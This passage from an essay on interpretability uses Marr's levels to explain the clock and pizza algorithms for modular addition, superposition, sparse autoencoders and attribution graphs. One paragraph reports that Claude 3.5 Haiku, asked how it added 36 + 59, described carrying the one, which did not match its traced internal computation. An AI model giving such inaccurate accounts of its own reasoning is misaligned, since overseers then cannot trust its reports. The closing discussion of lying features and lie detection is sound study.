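| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads its closest rival by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

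### The evidence for the algorithm

The first clue was that the embeddings were periodic. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to break them down into waves across the numbers 0 to 112. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had significant strength, and the later parts of the network used five of these.

Single units were periodic too. The activity of unit 0, for instance, followed a wave of frequency 42. For 433 of the 512 units in the layer, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. The units also affected the output at the same frequencies. For example, the 44 units tuned to frequency 14 influenced the scores almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency.

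For each of the five frequencies, the network represents the angle of the sum along two directions in the units' joint activity, not in any single unit. Activity along one direction follows the cosine of that angle, and activity along the other follows its sine. The predicted cosine and sine waves explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation along these ten directions.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the network to test the explanation. Replacing the activity of the 433 units with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly raised the loss. Removing everything else from the scores lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When they removed the ten directions from the units' activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

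The algorithm also explained the delay in learning. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the training pairs without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them increasingly, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only when the penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. A test of the network's answers alone would have suggested that it learned to add suddenly.

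### What the units showed and what the mathematics added

Nanda credits his co-author Tom Lieberum with noticing the periodicity early in the project, before Nanda worked out the algorithm. Inspecting the network therefore provided the clue, as well as facts that nobody could have derived from the task, such as which five frequencies the network used.

But a physiologist with a perfect tuning curve for unit 0 would know only that its activity rises and falls 42 times between 0 and 112. Connecting this with addition requires knowing that remainders behave like positions on a circle and that products of sines and cosines give the sine and cosine of a sum. Nanda and colleagues knew both facts. They also knew from the start what the network computed, which is Marr's computational level, and used the mathematics to draw up a short list of algorithms to look for.

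Networks also learn modular multiplication, but their units seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, and researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to an analysis designed for addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a fixed number, because the exponents can then be added. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponents of 2 and 6 are therefore 2 and 3, which add to 5. The fifth power of 3 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 times 6 is divided by 7.

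Suppose a unit's activity is the cosine of 60 degrees times the exponent. For the numbers 1 to 6 in order, its activity is 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which looks irregular. In the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the same unit gives 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, a single smooth wave. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* rearranged the analysis this way, the embedding needed only a few frequencies and the units fell into clear groups. The pattern had been in the recordings all along, but researchers needed the right algebra to see it, which supports Marr's caution about recordings.

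### The pizza algorithm

A network can also use a circle without adding the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and found that some of their networks seemed to use a different one, which they called the pizza.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 225 degrees from 12. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, at 45 degrees. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. This requires only absolute values, which two ordinary units can compute, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplying values from the two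 inputs, which attention can do.

The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers. The additional factor makes the pizza algorithm's answer less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. The factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but 0 for 1 and 7. Because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line.

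Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed, so that it could only add the two embeddings. Both answered every pair correctly. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one of this network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. The network's accuracy fell to 33 percent, and the errors occurred at particular differences between a and b. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91 percent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention was still 100 percent accurate with three circles.

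*The Clock and the Pizza* also measures whether a small change to either number's embedding has the same effect on the network's output scores. The effects should match in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, but not in the clock algorithm, which multiplies one number's values by the other's. The similarity between the effects was 99 percent with fixed attention and 33 percent with ordinary attention.

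Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks may have combined both algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

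### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are variants of one algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that one can identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. On a clock, frequency 3 moves each hour by 90 degrees, so 3, 7 and 11 share a position. Frequency 4 moves each hour by 120 degrees, so 3, 6, 9 and 12 share a position. If the answer is in both sets, it must be 3.

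With a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, no two numbers share a position exactly, but some are close together. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours, and several frequencies together identify it. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear answer should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number in their clock, pizza and simpler networks did grow this way. They compared the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store the points still to be visited differently.

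The shared template is better understood as a less detailed description at Marr's algorithmic level than as a description at the computational level, where McCracken and colleagues place it. Their networks all compute the same function by design, and the template describes how they do it. The template is also very permissive, since McCracken and colleagues note that any unit with wave-like activity satisfies the theorem behind it. Their prediction about the number of frequencies is therefore better evidence for the template than the units' fit to it.

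Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also have nearly the same internal geometry. They examined one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking in each at the inputs to the units tuned to one frequency. In both networks, two axes explained more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. They concluded that the pure clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally.

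They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers excited each unit most. In networks with fixed or ordinary attention, the two numbers were close together on the unit's circle for most units. A third design receives the two numbers side by side and keeps their angles separate. It differed from fixed attention more than five times as much as ordinary attention did.

But some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' other results support Zhong and colleagues. On the measure that compares the effects of changing each embedding, the two attention designs differed by more than half as much as either differed from the third design. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this difference small, but that description is hard to accept. They also found that ordinary attention makes a few units respond directly to the sum, as the clock algorithm requires, and suggest that attention is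 too weak to do this for every unit.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows why good fits have not settled the dispute. A clock model explained 81 percent of the variation in artificial scores generated by the pizza formula, and a pizza model explained the same share of the variation in clock scores. The paper's own networks, trained with a modulus of 31 under several learning rules, produced scores that hardly depended on the difference between the two numbers being added, which made them clocks by Zhong's criterion. However, networks that keep the two angles separate also produce scores of this kind, so the scores alone cannot show what a network computed between input and output.

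Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms matters for Marr's claim that the levels are only loosely coupled. If they are different, networks given the same task and data can learn either one, and a small change in the hardware determines which. If they are variants of one algorithm, the task and the training method limit the choice of algorithm more than Marr's cash register example suggests, and an explanation of one network should largely apply to others.

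Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and Marr gave no rule for this. The shared template is enough to predict how many frequencies a network needs for a larger modulus, but predicting which sums are hardest for it also requires knowing whether it relies on midpoints. The evidence therefore supports a weaker kind of loose coupling, in which many networks share a general strategy but the hardware affects the steps. It also shows that changing the hardware can change the algorithm while every answer stays the same.

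### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, where sums can be any size and the model has to carry digits. Researchers do not know beforehand whether a model has learned one procedure, several, or a collection of shortcuts.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that three medium-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a line that winds around circles of several sizes as it rises. A number's position along the line gives its approximate size, and its position on a circle with a period of 10 gives its last digit. For 36 + 59, the last digits are at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 180 degrees, the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock algorithm.

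A model could instead add positions along the straight part of the helix, as a slide rule adds lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles make the answer more accurate because the straight part is noisy. In preliminary tests, they estimated that GPT-J, one of the models, would make many more errors with the straight part alone. Greater accuracy is a good reason for a model to use circles, and people use digits for a similar reason.

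Many other studies support the periodic representation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes it as universal among language models, although other features of the representation depend on the data, the architecture, the optimizer and how the model divides text into pieces. But a pattern found in every model is weak evidence about how any one of them adds. It is less certain that the models use the clock algorithm than that they represent numbers periodically, since researchers still dispute whether even small networks, which they can test on every input, use it.

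Other work suggests that models combine an approximate calculation with an exact one. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that some layers use slow waves to estimate the size of a sum, while attention uses fast waves to work out remainders. In 2025 Anthropic traced a similar division in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum and another used the 6 and the 9 to find that it ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 90 and 99, only 95 fits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the traced paths. The tracing used a simplified substitute for the model, so it is weaker evidence than Nanda's analysis of a network's own weights.

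*Close enough?* also describes a finding that models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as a single symbol. This is closer to Marr's carrying procedure than the trigonometric account is, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because a circuit for one digit could itself use a circle. *Close enough?* also summarizes an account in which a carry is a noisy internal signal. On this account, mistakes in long sums are often off by one because noise pushes the signal past the boundary between digits. An advantage of this account is that it predicts which mistakes a model makes.

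The most specific claim about units comes from a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, described in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds with a circuit of 28 units in one layer. The model uses the same units for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls the algorithm truly general and reliable. The reuse is good evidence that the units do more than recall particular sums, but it does not show that the algorithm works for numbers of any length.

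*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm, and that sets of units spread through the network carry out these heuristics. *Rethinking Evaluation* adds evidence from a smaller Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The model's activity clearly encoded the last digit of each number but barely encoded the last digit of their sum. Improving this representation did not stop accuracy from collapsing when the numbers had more digits than those in training.

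This failure is evidence against a general carrying procedure, which would work for numbers of any length. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that can carry might still fail on longer numbers if it does not correctly represent which digit is in which position.

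## Neurons and learned features in language models

For most of a language model's abilities other than addition, such as continuing a contract or a joke, researchers have no list of known algorithms to look for. Many have therefore started with the units and tried to label as many as they could.

### Labelling every unit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In each layer, a block of units much like those in image-recognition networks processes the output of the attention heads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to try to label all 307,200 of these units in GPT-2 XL, a much less capable model that OpenAI had released in 2019.

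The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* describes the procedure. GPT-4 receives pieces of text along with the unit's activity and writes a short label, such as "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then uses the label to predict how active the unit would be on each token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the unit's real activity.

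OpenAI reported that over 1,000 units had labels scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained units were not very interesting. The method worked worse on larger models, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

Even a high score can be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that each score came from only ten texts, five containing the tokens that activated the unit most and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random texts will include such a text only about 0.5 percent of the time, so the wrong label will nearly always get a perfect score.

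Roughly 1,700 labels, the best 0.6 percent, scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues audited 300 of them. For each label, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted it and searched a large collection of text for whatever else activated the unit. On average, 64 percent of the fitting words activated the unit, and only 50 percent of what activated it fitted the label. One unit labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about a class on Wednesday and in another about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday". The labels were still far better than labels taken at random from other units, which had almost no success.

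The audit also tested whether the model uses these units as their labels suggest. For example, an experimenter can give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and set a supposed "years" unit to the activity it had for a different year. If the unit carries the year, the answer should change to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the units they tested carried the concepts in their labels. The test is strict, because if 20 units carry the year together, changing one may not change the answer. But the result still counts against reading the year from one unit.

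OpenAI illustrates a limitation of automatic labelling with a unit that responds to full stops. The unit might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases. Automatic labelling aims to describe a unit's responses, which is the first of the three claims people make by calling a unit interpretable, but it does not describe the unit's role.

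### More features than units

Many units are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The prefrontal cells with mixed selectivity also respond to several things, but these are parts of one task.

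One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units, as overlapping directions in the units' joint activity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list of features x, compresses it into a smaller number of units h, and then tries to recover the list:

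h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a set of biases. Training reduces the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Suppose there are three features but only two units. The network can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

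To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only feature 1 is present, the units' activities are 1 and 0, and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two −½ readings are interference, since features 2 and 3 are absent and should give 0. The cut-off at zero changes both to 0, so the network recovers the list exactly.

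If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activities are 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the network recovers nothing.

Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has strength 1 when present. The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a unit each and always guess the average, p, for feature 3. The expected squared errors are

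separate units: p − p²

three directions: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Chance that a feature is present | Error with separate units | Error with three directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

When features are present 1 percent of the time, superposition reduces the error by a factor of about 65, because two features rarely occur together. The cut-off at zero is just as important, because without it a single feature would cause two errors of −½ every time it appeared, and the error would be lower if the network ignored feature 3.

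Someone recording the second unit in this network would see its activity rise with feature 2 and fall with feature 3. The network represents both features, though neither unit represents either one on its own.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks. When features were common, a network with 20 features and five units stored only the five most important. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When all the features were equally important, some formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers were unsure how much of this geometry would generalize beyond their toy model. Superposition could work better in a large model than in this example. With thousands of units, there are far more nearly perpendicular directions than units, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller than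 ½.

The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but not that it causes every polysemantic unit. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training language models in which very few units were active at once, and in the extreme case only one. The units were still polysemantic, which can be explained with a small calculation.

Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. A model has one unit that is either on or off. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct token.

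- If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82.
- If the unit responds to A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit, although only one unit exists and nothing overlaps.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

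If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model's features exist as directions in its activity, and researchers have to find them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. They train it on a large record of a model's activity. For each token, it takes the list of activities x and does the following:

1. It computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ a learned constant.
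2. It rebuilds the activity from these strengths, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., where dᵢ is the direction of feature i.
3. During training, it adjusts all its weights to reduce the loss.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + ...)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, |dᵢ|, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

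The three directions above show how the penalty helps. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present, so that the activities are 0.5 and 0.87. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1) all reproduce these activities exactly. Their penalties are 2λ, 3.5λ and 5λ. The true combination has the smallest penalty, so here the three feature strengths can be recovered from only two activities.

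But if features 1 and 2 always occur together, the autoencoder can do better still by learning the single direction (0.5, 0.87). This rebuilds the activity with a strength of 1 and a penalty of only λ, but the autoencoder learns one feature where the model has two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate features that always occur together.

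More powerful methods than autoencoders exist for finding sparse combinations, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them, partly because such methods might find features in the activity that the model itself cannot recover. An autoencoder is about as simple as one of the model's layers, so it should be about as good as a layer at recovering features.

### What the autoencoders found

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 units. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

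One of its features responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Even the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The feature did not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activated another feature instead.

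The effect of removing the feature is better evidence than the feature's responses. The autoencoder receives no information about the model's predictions, so nothing in the training would make a feature's effects match its responses.

To check more than a few hand-picked features, one of the researchers scored 162 features and units without knowing which were which. He judged samples from the whole range of their activity, because polysemantic units often look simple at the top of their range. The median unit scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A language model given only a feature's label could also identify which tokens the feature made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for units and 50 percent for guessing.

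The features did not capture everything the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues warned against taking such percentages at face value, because the last few percent may require a very large number of rare features.

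The number of features for one kind of text also depends on the size of the autoencoder. For base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, the smallest autoencoder had one feature, the one with 4,096 features had three, and a larger one had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of the three features responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text.

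Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activity. In the largest autoencoder, however, 65 percent of the features were "dead", meaning inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

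The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest responses were to mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. In this it resembles the neuron that responded to both Halle Berry's face and her written name. When the researchers raised the feature far above its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Nobody has done a similar experiment on a concept cell such as the Halle Berry neuron.

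Templeton and colleagues also found features for lying, flattery, dangerous weapons and security flaws in code. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these features, since a model can recognize a lie in a text without being prone to lie itself.

### Are these the model's own features?

Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description, though they had some evidence for the first view. They trained two copies of their model from different random starting points, each with its own autoencoder. The typical feature in one copy had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar feature in the other, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

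In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. They found similar differences between runs in several layers of three models. Autoencoders with the penalty described above shared more features across runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

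Feature splitting may explain part of the disagreement. If a model distinguishes a hundred uses of the word "the", two autoencoders with room for ten each might group them differently, and both sets of features could describe something real. But then a researcher cannot treat one autoencoder's features as a full inventory of what the model represents. The model may represent deception even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. This is true even when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

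Researchers have also tested whether the features come from what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their trained model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. In 2025, however, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that automatic labelling gave similar scores to features from trained models and from randomly initialized ones.

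The two results can be reconciled. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "file" in it, which is easy to label. A high labelling score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Features that combine many different words and pictures, or that change the model's output in a way that fits their label, are much harder to explain by token information alone.

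Researchers also compared autoencoders with simpler tools. A probe is a readout trained on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on more than 100 data sets and found that those built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. The same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Putting the request in the prompt worked best for steering. Subtracting the average activity on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it worked better than autoencoders for detection.

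Kenny Peng and colleagues replied with a 2025 paper titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". This division of labour is reasonable, because a probe needs someone to name the concept and collect examples, and nobody would have trained a probe for base64 that decodes into text. But accepting it means giving up part of the original hope. If autoencoders had found the model's true features, we would expect those features to be the best available tools for acting on the concepts they represent.

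### Tracing how features interact

Even a perfect list of features would not show how a model gets from its input to its answer. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Researchers replace the model's blocks of units with learned features, run the prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows.

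One example was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This comes close to the third claim about interpretability, because it gives the Texas features a role in a sequence of steps and tests a prediction about that role. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

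The restriction to one prompt is deliberate, because a diagram of all the weights would include meaningless connections along with the useful ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In the example with three directions, suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to feature 1 and has weights of 1 and 0 on the two units. Feature 1 then has an effective weight of 1 on it, but features 2 and 3 each have a weight of −½ that serves no purpose.

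On a prompt where only feature 1 is present, features 2 and 3 contribute nothing, so the graph leaves them out. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. They consider these weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than on one example. Interference weights may be common even in a small model. The Arabic features in Bricken's two models responded to nearly the same text (a correlation of 0.91), but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features clearly raised the scores of Arabic tokens, but most of their other effects looked like noise.

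In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of inspection. They trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. This makes it harder for a unit to take part in many unrelated computations. Bricken's group had tried to limit how many units are active, which does not prevent one unit from representing several things.

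The researchers then removed everything a model did not need for a single simple task. One such task was to close a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to read. One unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single ones from double ones, and an attention head then copied the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. A person could write this algorithm as a program, so it passes Marr's test better than a list of features does.

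Models trained to be readable are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to make them much larger while keeping them readable. A readable circuit in such a model also doesn't show how an ordinary model does the same task. Gao and colleagues' result is consistent with work on the fly's visual system, where Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse connections made the circuit's activity easier to predict.

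### A new unit for an old assumption

Dechter questioned the assumption that some description of the hardware can be read as cognition. Researchers who look for features still make that assumption, but with directions in place of neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour and offers features as better units of analysis.

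Replacing neurons with learned features answers one objection to single-unit explanation. If a model stores its features in superposition, asking what one unit represents is the wrong question, and Bricken's comparisons show that features are much easier to describe than units. The replacement does not answer Marr's main objection, because the autoencoder's loss depends only on the activity and not on what the model is doing. An autoencoder trained on Marr's cash register might find a feature for "carry the one", but not the reason a shop should add prices.

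To understand why Bricken's base64 feature for digits makes another digit unlikely, the researchers needed to know how the model's text is divided into tokens. Two adjacent digits usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another digit. This is the kind of explanation Marr wanted, because it gives the reason the prediction is right and relies on facts about the text and the task, which lie outside the feature itself. However, the researchers looked for it only after the autoencoder had revealed the feature. Theory also followed recording in the case of grid cells, which Pillow cites against Marr.

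Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that this order of work is more promising in artificial networks than in brains. In a 2021 note, he listed advantages that researchers studying artificial networks have over neuroscientists. They can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, they know every connection and its strength, and they can silence any unit or design inputs to excite it. In image-recognition networks, the same weights recur at every position, which greatly reduces the number of different units to study. Different laboratories can also examine exactly the same network, whereas no two animals have the same brain.

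These advantages explain why claims in this field have been tested so quickly. Paulo and Belrose could repeat an analysis on the same model with a different starting point, and a physiologist cannot do the same with a cat. But Jonas and Kording had nearly the same access to their microprocessor. Complete access removes the problem of missing data that Robinson complained about, but it does little about Marr's two difficulties, the size of the system and the problem of recognizing a representation. Autoencoders are meant to address both, and the 30 percent overlap between runs suggests they have only partly succeeded.

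### Proposals to use Marr's levels

Three 2024 papers proposed using Marr's levels to organize the study of AI models. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare the field to psychology in the mid-twentieth century, when psychologists turned from behaviour alone to mental representations and processes. They divide the work into semantic interpretation, which studies what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. Semantic interpretation includes probes and sparse autoencoders, and algorithmic interpretation includes circuit tracing.

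Both parts belong to Marr's second level. Davies and Khakzar point out that without them, the levels apply only trivially to a trained model. Describing its representations as lists of numbers and its algorithm as multiplying them by its weights would be true of every network and so would explain nothing about any of them.

He and colleagues instead count circuit studies as work on the implementation level, and judge that most interpretability research has been done there, with some on algorithms. The disagreement is about what a circuit diagram explains. A diagram that names units and their connections describes an implementation. If it also shows that the model first finds the state and then its capital, it describes an algorithm, which another model could carry out with different features. The Dallas graph contains both kinds of information, so neither classification is wrong. But a researcher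 who claims to have found an algorithm should be able to state it without mentioning the features.

Martina Vilas and colleagues, whose work He and colleagues also discuss, stress that the levels constrain one another. Knowing the task narrows down the possible algorithms, as it did for the networks that add, and knowing the hardware narrows them further. Their view is closer to Poggio's later one than to Marr's advice to start at the top level.

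According to He and colleagues, researchers have neglected the computational level most. They use deception as an example. At the implementation level, one asks which parts of a model are involved when it gives a false answer. At the algorithmic level, one asks how it represents and combines the truth and the intention to deceive. The computational questions, which come first, are what counts as lying for an AI system, which inputs and internal states determine whether it lies, and what purpose the lie serves in its overall behaviour. Templeton's features for lying do not settle these questions. Researchers would label a feature "lying" if it responded to lies in novels, news reports and the model's own answers, but anyone using it as a lie detector would still have to decide which of those cases to detect.
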